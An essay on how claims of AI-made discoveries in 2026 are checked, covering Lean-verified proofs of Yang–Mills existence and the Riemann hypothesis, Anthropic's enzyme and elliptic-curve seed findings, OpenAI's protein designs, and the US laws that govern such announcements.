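Suppose a paper claims that a − b is never negative, whatever whole numbers a and b are. The claim is false, because 2 − 3 is −1. But if the person formalizing it declares a and b to be natural numbers, Lean will accept a valid proof, because its subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the answer should be negative. Declaring a and b to be integers, which include the negative numbers, fixes the mistake, and then no proof will compile.

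Buzzard gives an example of the opposite error. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right but allows zeros, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove a false statement, so people soon notice the mistake. The subtraction error is more dangerous because the flawed statement can still be proved.

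A separately written statement file protects against some of these errors. *SafeVerify* compares two files. The target file contains the definitions and the statement, with a gap in place of the proof, and someone who didn't write the proof can write this file. The submission contains the proof. The program runs both files through the kernel again and checks that the submission proves a theorem with the same name and exactly the same statement, without changing the definitions or adding axioms. The comparator program that AGMAI recommended does a similar job.

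In the subtraction example, a target file that used integers would expose the faulty proof, but one that used natural numbers would not, so a competent person still has to read the target file.

That can take a few minutes or many weeks. According to Xena, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, because Lean's library Mathlib doesn't yet contain them. The statement in Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the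 list, and the statement would be false and unprovable. But a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove.

Buzzard also looked at the Lean code that accompanied OpenAI's October release. By his count, 290 of the theorems came with code, and in around 38 of those cases, or about 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw a Lean file next to a paper could easily have assumed that it covered that paper's main theorem.

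The written argument needs its own check. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, argues that the Lean proof OpenAI supplied for its Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. That wouldn't make the theorem any less true, but people will study the written proof, and it could contain a mistake that the Lean version avoids.

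### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a kind of theory that physicists now use to describe the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Particles called gluons carry this force between quarks. "Pure" Yang–Mills theory leaves out the quarks. Physicists have compared predictions from Yang–Mills theories with experiments for decades, but they calculate by approximation, and nobody had proved that the exact theory they were approximating was well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had proved that such a theory exists.

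The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem, described in Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, also asks for a proof of the mass gap, which means that any state of the theory other than empty space has at least some fixed, positive amount of energy. This is surprising for a theory of gluons, which have no rest mass. Antipov (2026) points out in a Russian explainer, *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, that most of the mass of ordinary matter comes from the motion and interaction of such particles. A theory can exist without a mass gap, so OpenAI's proof leaves the second half of the problem unsolved and the million-dollar prize unclaimed.

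The announcement also covered results in mathematics and computer science. The Chinese site DoNews (2026) reports that OpenAI assigned an outside team of "shepherds" to each of the three fields. Each team was to understand and verify the proofs, explain them, check the credit given to earlier work and decide how to release the material. OpenAI had also picked reviewers for the unit distance proof in May, but kept control of that release.

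### What the five physicists checked

The physics team consists of Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say in their November 25 statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that OpenAI approached them with a claim they had "neither expected nor solicited". The statement doesn't explain how OpenAI chose these five people.

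The committee members were well qualified. Gross, the chair, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, Jaffe had co-written the official prize problem, and Douglas had experience with Lean. Their independence is harder to judge, because the company whose work they reviewed had approached them. But they signed their names and publicly criticized the work, which counts in their favor.

The committee relied on Lean to check that each logical step was valid. On November 3, Douglas and colleagues wrote that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof agreed with the written one.

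The check showed that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Earlier work by Douglas shows how that can happen. In March, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, proved in Lean that a much simpler four-dimensional theory, whose particles never interact, satisfies a standard list of axioms for quantum fields. A theorem stating only that some four-dimensional theory satisfies those axioms would therefore follow from their result and establish nothing about Yang–Mills. OpenAI's theorem presumably stated more than that, but not enough to identify the theory as Yang–Mills.

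The test needed repair, so the committee wrote stronger ones. The five physicists accepted the proof because OpenAI's construction passed them, confirming that the model had constructed the right theory.

They also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". Miller had made a similar complaint about OpenAI's sphere-packing proof in August, and AGMAI had since told companies to trace the sources of their ideas before release. Lean can't help with this, because it checks only whether an argument is correct, not who thought of it first. Specialists can judge credit, but in a small field they may be the ones who deserve it. Members of a committee like this should therefore declare any interest they have in the works they say should have been credited.

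### Holding back a checked proof

The decision to withhold the material was controversial. In late October, AGMAI had argued that there was no scientific reason for OpenAI to keep holding back a proof once the machine check was complete. Douglas and colleagues answer that argument fairly well for Yang–Mills. The computer check had settled whether the formal proof was valid, but it couldn't settle "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They recommend holding such material for a short, fixed period, then releasing it with an account of what it establishes.

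Even so, they gave up the practice. They wrote that a group applying a policy of delay shouldn't also set it, and that physicists should discuss the matter openly, preferably through a professional society. Until then, they would not delay release. On November 25 they published all the remaining OpenAI material they had, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems they knew of. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), gives the group a task that extends beyond pure Yang–Mills theory and includes possible completions of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles and forces.

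The new arrangement seems better than the old one. Labeling the statement as unchecked warns readers about the main risk, and they can start looking for missing citations immediately. The committee's experience supports this. Since the construction passed the stronger tests, early readers wouldn't have believed a false theorem. They might have relied on a formal statement that was too weak, but the label would have warned them of that risk.

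### A proof with no paper

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. He posted a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files, which contained about 17 million lines and no explanatory comments. He did not release a paper, and he chose not to publish a prose version, drafted with Claude, that ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Maier reports that the note gives a timeline from October 6 to November 16 and sketches the method. The proof adapts an older argument about a simpler, related problem, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for the adaptation. He admits he has not yet mastered large parts of the proof. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes his careful wording: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof".

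Anthropic had followed a more conventional process in August, when Claude produced a partial result about the zeta function. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied the result to understand it and compare it with earlier work, while another employee helped Claude formalize it. That approach wouldn't have worked for 250,000 pages, which two mathematicians couldn't have read in the four days between the end of Alpöge's timeline and his announcement.

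The statement of the theorem, at least, was short, and Alpöge hadn't written it. The hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib already contained a formal version that specialists had vetted. It excludes those even negative numbers and also the number 1, where the function is infinite but Lean has to assign it a value. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that Alpöge couldn't have tailored this version to what he was able to prove, because it existed before the proof.

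### One day of checking

Buzzard had published four questions about AI-written Lean proofs only eight days before the announcement. Readers should find out if the Lean statement means the same as the ordinary one, if the files compile, if they really prove that statement, and if the proof gets through only because of a bug in Lean. On November 21 the people who develop and use Lean and Mathlib answered all four in the proof's favor. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof and describes the checks:

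1. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

2. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the Riemann hypothesis and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

3. Several kernels accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

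4. The volunteers checked an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports that all his own checks finished without errors on November 21 and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. But the communities had declared their confidence before all the planned checks were complete. On the morning of November 22, some kernel runs over the full export were still going, and Buzzard was waiting for the official comparator run. These unfinished runs were a small risk because so much had already passed, but a certificate should list them.

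Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if every checking program had an unnoticed bug. The result also depends on people reading the short Mathlib statement correctly, but many people have read it. The Riemann hypothesis is now proved about as securely as any theorem of comparable difficulty.

Checking a proof this large takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Outsiders can't be fully independent of a company if they need its computers. Rubinstein used his university's servers instead.

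On November 25 a shorter version appeared, which Luke Sernau and his Anthropic colleagues had written with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein's group finished checking it the next day, and all six kernels in the comparator run accepted it. If Anthropic had waited five days, readers might have started with this version. Waiting would have done mathematicians very little harm, because most already assumed the hypothesis was true.

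The company may have had other reasons to hurry. Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut and wrote that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with the company's leaders. He rejected the cynical interpretation. We can't tell from the dates alone who is right, but a company about to sell shares has an interest in when such news comes out, so Anthropic should explain the constraint.

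### Who answers for the proof

AHM objected on the day of the announcement. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it complained that nobody could be fully certain the proof was correct, nobody understood it, and nobody could reasonably claim responsibility for it. AHM also called for democratic oversight of AI companies, a demand that goes well beyond how they publish proofs.

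The complaint about correctness was weak, and the next day's certification weakened it further, although the Lean and Mathlib communities didn't mention AHM. No human-refereed proof is fully certain either. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

AHM was right that nobody understood the proof. Alpöge said much the same, and the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Rubinstein quickly produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it doesn't prove but reduces to 13 further assumptions. He calls the guide a work in progress. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that it will take years to distill the proof's ideas.

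The complaint about responsibility is only partly right. Alpöge put his name to the proof, and his reputation would have suffered if it had failed, so someone did take responsibility for the claim. But he couldn't tell a colleague why a particular step works or whether it resembles a step in an older paper. For proofs like this, AGMAI asks companies for much fuller documentation than a four-page note and uncommented code.

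AHM also says the corporate model of proof seems "designed to excuse humans from responsibility", but there is little evidence for this motive. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, and he plans to write it up properly and give talks about it. If he does, he will take on an author's usual duties, though later than usual.

### What each check achieved

| | Yang–Mills | Riemann hypothesis |
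|---|---|---|
| Validity of the steps | Lean | Lean and several independent kernels |
| Statement match | Five physicists wrote stronger tests than OpenAI's | Volunteers compared the theorem with an existing definition |
| Credit to earlier work | The committee found it inadequate | The certification didn't cover it |
| Time from announcement to verdict | At most 30 days | One day, with some checks still running |
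| Public access during the check | The committee withheld material | Anyone could download the proof |

In those 30 days, the committee did work that Lean could not have done. It needed the time because the Yang–Mills statement was new and difficult. For the Riemann hypothesis, specialists had done the equivalent work years before anyone had a proof. Mathematicians could do the same for other famous problems now by adding vetted statements to Mathlib. A company that proved one of these statements could then release the proof at once, and outsiders could confirm in a day or so that it matched the vetted statement.

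Nobody has found an equally quick way to check credit. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so tracing its sources may take far longer than the committee took to find missing credit in the Yang–Mills proof. Holding back a verified proof for that long would be unreasonable, but the company could publish a literature search with the first version and keep updating the search.

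### When a rival publishes first

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours after he did, he added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Masullo lost the chance to correct these problems in private, though he learned of them much sooner than he might have otherwise.

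Three days later, on November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. Once one company has published, a rival with its own proof has little reason to spend two weeks with outside reviewers, as OpenAI did in May, because each day of delay makes its proof look less independent. Both companies supplied Lean versions, which can be used to find invalid steps even when a release is rushed. But specialists now have to search two proofs for uncredited ideas instead of one.

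## Anthropic's biology and cryptography findings

Anthropic announced two findings outside mathematics in the fall of 2026. On September 23 it reported that Claude agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Other biologists soon disputed how new and important the finding was. On October 16 it reported that Claude had worked out where some unexplained numbers in US encryption standards came from. An outside cryptographer ran his own short program and published his confirmation the same day.

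### What the agents found

Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to defend themselves against viruses. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around these enzymes. One agent did each task and another checked it, and the agents could add more tasks as they worked. After 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, which Anthropic rounds to 950 agents, they had filed 19 reports for human review.

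One of the reports came from a side investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic said nobody had described the partner gene and the row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats around it. The company called the combination ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

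Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. These repeats are part of a bank of RNA guides. ART has a similar layout but lacks CRISPR's cas genes. According to Anthropic, only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA.

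Human scientists did the laboratory work, which showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on one virus, these RNAs made up up to 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection. Six Anthropic employees described the work in a technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), which the company released alongside the announcement without peer review. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer who had read the report, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

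Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) points out that Anthropic described Claude's share of the work in different ways. The announcement says the scientists only wrote the initial prompt and did the lab work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report says the search ran without human intervention, but that in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The announcement therefore describes the search fairly but overstates Claude's independence in the study as a whole.

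### A pattern without a known function

Some biologists objected that Anthropic had not discovered much. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a viral post that the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed. According to the post, finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what the cluster does.

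Anthropic had conceded the facts behind this objection. Yoon and colleagues say they haven't shown that the enzyme is active and don't know what ART does for the virus. When Anthropic last changed its announcement, on October 28, the summary still described the function as unknown.

Tang's *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, a study of the bacterial defense system DRT9, illustrates what it takes to show an enzyme's function. When a virus infects the cell, DRT9's enzyme makes long DNA strands of a single repeated letter, which stops the infection from spreading through the bacterial population. The researchers worked out the structure of the enzyme complex and identified the parts of the enzyme that probably start each strand. For ART, an obvious first experiment would be to disable the enzyme and see what changes for the virus.

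The history of CRISPR partly supports both sides. Researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but the first experiment showing that they help protect bacteria from viruses came in 2007. An unexplained pattern can be worth publishing, because other laboratories can start studying it. But CRISPR is a very favorable comparison. Anthropic's other examples, restriction enzymes and the enzyme used to copy DNA in PCR, were also huge successes, so they don't show how often an odd pattern leads nowhere.

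Anthropic could have described ART as an unexplained pattern and left the word "discovers" out of the announcement's title. This would have reduced publicity somewhat without causing any delay.

### Mestre's unpublished work

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had found them in 2022 in jumbo phages, bacterial viruses with very large genomes, and his team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". The team hadn't published its findings. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper, "Many of us know about these systems."

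Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". Both sides may be right, since Anthropic has a fair claim to the first public description even if its agents weren't the first to notice the pattern. The word "novel" was as ambiguous here as in the A-Lab's paper.

The four years are weaker evidence than they sound, because Anthropic had already said that the enzyme was known. The important date is when Mestre's team noticed the repeats. He said the team had known about them for more than a year, which would be well before Anthropic formed its biology group in spring 2026. Dated drafts or analysis files could confirm this without Anthropic's help.

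If Shipman is right, Anthropic could probably have learned about the earlier work by asking a few more specialists. It could then have offered to publish at the same time as Mestre's team. Any specialist who saw the report might have published first, but Anthropic had already taken that risk with Zhang.

### Whether Claude learned from Mestre's chats

Mestre also had a more serious concern, that Anthropic might have trained later models on his team's unpublished research. The team had shared this research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story. It regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. Buckmaster had a similar worry about his Codex prompts in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

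Anthropic said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. This denial covers both ways the chats could have influenced the result. Mestre stopped using Claude anyway. On October 3, Bot Mutiny wrote that none of its sources had evidence that resolved the question.

There is some evidence that the agents didn't need his chats. A thorough search for systems built around reverse transcriptases could well have reached this enzyme without a hint. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude recognized the repeats directly in the DNA in the session transcripts, and they link this ability to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But a model that had learned about the repeats from a draft manuscript might have been more likely to examine that stretch of DNA, so this evidence can't rule out that the chats had an influence.

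Four kinds of records would help:

- The complete transcript of the agent's session would show why it turned to this enzyme, and whether it used any detail that appeared only in the team's drafts.
- Mestre's own chat history would show when his team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. If that was after the company had finished training the model, training can't be the explanation.
- A search of the training data could look for the team's DNA sequences, its sentences or the word "jumbotron".
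- Access logs would show whether anyone at Anthropic had opened the team's conversations.

Anthropic could also test this by giving the same DNA to an older Claude model whose training ended before the team mentioned the repeats. If that model also found them, there would be much less reason to suspect the chats. If it didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because the older model might be less capable.

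Privacy makes it difficult to publish these records. Claude conversations are private by default (Fortune, 2026), and Mestre can't give permission on behalf of other users whose text might be in the training data. His own chats contain his colleagues' unpublished results, which a rival laboratory could use. Even limited sharing can make chats public. In July 2026, chats that users had shared through a link appeared in Google search results, and many of the links still worked when Fortune reported the problem.

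An independent auditor could search the records with the team's permission and publish only the dates and the number of matches. The auditor would also need to know how Anthropic prepares its training data, because a search for exact phrases would miss a conversation that someone had summarized or rewritten. The audit wouldn't have had to delay the September announcement, because Anthropic could have preserved the records and arranged the audit after Mestre came forward.

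### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Many computer systems use elliptic curves to create digital signatures, which show that a message is genuine. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, published a set of standard curves in 2000. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives the equation for the curves in question:

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

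Here "mod p" means that only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number p matters. The signatures are secure because a certain calculation on the curve is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. As far as anyone knows, this is true for nearly every value of b. But in principle, someone who knew of a secret weakness could choose a b that made the calculation practical to reverse.

As a safeguard against this, the standard derives b from another number, called a seed, using a hash function. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can pick a convenient b and work backward to a seed. But someone could try huge numbers of seeds until one produced a weak curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. It had also put a backdoor into a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, so the suspicion was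 reasonable.

Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds, recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He couldn't remember the exact words, and he died in 2023. Later that year, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for anyone who could work out where the seeds came from.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gives the answer: "It's just timestamps". Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains the procedure, which works like this:

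1. Read the computer's clock as a number of seconds.

2. Use that number to start drand48, an ordinary random number generator.

3. Take 20 bytes from the generator as a candidate seed.

4. Hash the candidate, build the curve and test whether it meets the standard's conditions.

5. If it fails, take the next 20 bytes and try again.

For the curve called P-256, the clock read 871,696,354 seconds, or 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. The 1,842nd candidate from that starting point is the seed that NIST published. Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure in the programming language Go. His results match ten published seeds, which come from six clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998.

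### Why a matching number is strong evidence

A 20-byte seed has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values. Suppose the drand48 explanation was wrong and a researcher generated 10,000 candidates for each second of 1997 and 1998, or about 630 billion in total. The chance that any of them matched a particular published seed would be about 1 in 2 × 10³⁶. Valsorda found ten matches. Getting just one by luck would be practically impossible, even for a researcher who had tried a million wrong procedures first.

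Anyone can check this result by running Valsorda's program or writing another one, so accepting it doesn't require trusting Anthropic, Claude or the NSA. The match is also better evidence of what Solinas did than his own memory, which was apparently wrong.

The finding makes a deliberate backdoor much less plausible, because the procedure left the NSA few choices. Valsorda generously assumes that the agency could pick any second in two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, which gives about a billion options. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way of planting a weakness that relied on 2⁷⁰ options, roughly a trillion times as many. The finding rules out that method, but it doesn't prove that the curves have no weakness. The best evidence that they have none is that researchers have studied them for 25 years without finding one.

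Valsorda says he can't explain why about half of the seeds that pass all the known tests never appeared in the standard. For P-256, the 876th candidate passed too, but NIST published the 1,842nd. He suspects there may have been a bug in the original software. The missing seeds don't undermine his argument about backdoors, because his allowance of 16 choices covers them.

Recomputing the seeds can't show how much of the work Claude did. Ten Anthropic employees claimed the bounty, and someone would need the prompts and logs to tell how much the employees had helped. Cook notes that the search took some cleverness and a lot of brute force, and that it doesn't imply language models threaten encryption. Anthropic was restrained in its publicity this time, telling readers to enjoy "a fun closing chapter" and saying that most researchers already trusted the curves.

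### OpenAI's protein designs

Another result falls between these two cases because outsiders can check it, but only with a laboratory. On November 24, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task for which biologists usually use specialized models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding, or sticking, across a set of five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarizes a *Nature* news report.

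It is hard to say how good 11% is. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) says that 10% to 15% is typical today, based on a public collection of designs. In Anthropic's test, 354 of Claude's 1,320 designs (about 27%) bound to their targets. But the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so a company's choice of targets can greatly change its average. The two companies' figures therefore don't show which model is better.

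Specialized models also helped in both cases. OpenAI used them to help supply the proteins' sequences and choose candidates, while Claude ran publicly available design programs. To find out what GPT-6.2 added, someone would have to run the same specialized models without it, on the same targets and with a similar amount of computing.

To repeat the binding tests, an outside laboratory would need the sequence of every design that OpenAI tested, including the failures. It would also need to know the exact form of each target, how OpenAI measured binding and how strong a signal counted as success. With that information, it could make the proteins without access to GPT-6.2. It could test a random sample instead of every design. If 11% of the designs truly bind, a random sample of 100 should usually contain between 5 and 17 that do.

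Showing that GPT-6.2 can do this again is harder, because outsiders would need the model, the prompts, the specialized programs and the computing budget, and would have to test a new set of designs.

Anthropic's test, reported in August, is a useful precedent. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Anthropic gave other laboratories plenty of material they could use by sharing its prompts and experimental data, and it disclosed that it had left out a sixteenth target because the results were inconclusive. However, Anthropic chose the targets itself and still planned further measurements to confirm the hit rates.

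### Matching disclosure to the claim

How much a company needs to disclose depends on how others can check each claim, and a single announcement may contain several claims.

| Claim | How an outsider can check it | What the company should provide |
|---|---|---|
| The seeds came from drand48 and a clock | Run a short program | The procedure and the clock readings |
| A row of repeats lies beside the enzyme | Examine the DNA | The sequences and their locations |
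| The repeats produce short RNAs | Reanalyze the data or repeat the experiment | The raw data and laboratory protocol |
| About 11% of the protein designs bind | Make and test a random sample | Every design, the targets and the test method |
| Claude found ART without help from Mestre's chats | Audit private records | Access for an independent auditor |

Anthropic had little reason to delay publishing the seed finding, since anyone who doubted it could test it immediately. It could also have published the DNA pattern quickly, as long as it claimed no more than the evidence supported. Outsiders can't use the published biology to test the claim about Mestre's chats. Until an auditor has examined the records, Anthropic's denial and Mestre's suspicion are both unverified claims by interested parties.

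## Laws and outside evaluators that could enforce a standard

Anthropic could refuse the kind of audit that would settle Mestre's complaint, just as any company can ignore AGMAI's recommendations. US regulators have some power over what companies announce, because federal law forbids deceiving customers and investors. But lawmakers didn't write those laws with theorems in mind, and courts have been careful to protect scientific debate. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, but only on safety.

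### Advertising and the Workado case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. Under a policy it has applied since the 1980s, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. To decide how much evidence is enough, the FTC considers factors such as what the evidence would cost, how much harm a false claim could do, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable.

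In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company that advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from testing it on academic text. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing but never tested it on such text.

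The students had tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Their best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. If both figures came from one test with 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written texts, the model would have caught 532 of the AI-written texts and correctly cleared 958 of the human-written ones.

A coin toss would get about 500 right in each group. When the FTC announced the case, an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss", and the announcement gave 53% as its accuracy on general text. This overstated how poorly the product performed, although 74.5% is still far below the accuracy Workado advertised.

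The FTC approved a final order against Workado on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm FKKS. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of any AI-detection product unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost up to $53,088.

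The order binds only Workado. Other companies must still follow the general rule, but it is less clear what evidence they need. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about a model's training and testing. Since the FTC considers what experts think reasonable, recommendations like AGMAI's could eventually carry some legal weight when a company uses a research result to sell a product.

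The FTC would find it harder to challenge OpenAI's 25% score on FrontierMath than Workado's claim, because OpenAI had tested its own model on the benchmark it cited. But customers never got the model or settings behind that score, so the FTC would have to decide whether buyers reasonably understood the 25% as a promise about the product.

### When an announcement misleads investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act when a company misleads investors about something important to their decisions. In January 2025 it settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found that people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. For a time, Presto had also used another company's speech technology without telling investors.

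An honest process record would have revealed both problems. An AI company could face a similar case if it told investors that a model had found a proof on its own when its staff had supplied the main idea. The SEC would still have to show that the difference mattered to investors, which would be easier if the company was selling shares on the promise of automated research.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under one part of the main securities antifraud rule, but they can sue over half-truths. A company that announces 100 solved problems without mentioning its failures might therefore be safe, but it would take a greater risk by advertising a 50% success rate without saying that it counted only the easiest problems.

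These laws also cover sales of private shares, but a listed company has many more investors who might complain. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, so it has more reason than before to describe Claude's discoveries carefully.

An honest mathematical mistake is unlikely to count as securities fraud. Investors suing under the main antifraud rule must show that the company made a misleading statement knowingly or recklessly. The sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts doesn't look deliberate or reckless. A missing citation can matter a great deal to another mathematician without affecting the share price.

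### Legal protection for scientific debate

In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York had to decide when a scientific article can be false advertising. ONY made a drug that helps premature babies breathe. A rival manufacturer had paid for a study, published in a peer-reviewed journal, that found fewer deaths among babies who received the rival's drug. ONY sued the manufacturer, its US distributor Cornerstone and others. ONY said the authors had left out important data about how long the babies stayed in the hospital, but didn't claim they had made any up.

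The court ruled against ONY. It held that a false-advertising claim can't be based on conclusions that authors draw from non-fraudulent data, provided they describe the data and methods accurately and scientists still legitimately disagree about the subject. The court reasoned that other researchers are better placed than judges to settle such disputes. It also protected promotional material that accurately repeated the article's conclusions.

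Other courts have since considered where this protection ends. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), a federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld a ruling against two companies that had used disputed scientific claims about a competitor's plastic in their marketing. The companies could keep publishing research, but they couldn't use the claims to sell their product. In *Pacira v. American Society of Anesthesiologists* (2023), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia followed *ONY* and dismissed a drug company's suit over critical journal articles.

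A free proof posted online is much more like a journal article than a sales brochure. Nobody pays for the theorem, and a customer choosing a chatbot is unlikely to care whether the proof is right. So advertising law wouldn't help Stephen Miller get credit for the idea in OpenAI's sphere-packing proof. Copyright law probably wouldn't either, since it protects how an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself.

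The company is more exposed legally when it uses the proof to advertise. "This theorem is true" is a scientific claim, while "our model can do this for you" is a claim about a product, even if both appear in the same blog post. An unreleased model falls between the two, because customers can't buy it yet but its success may help sell the company's other models.

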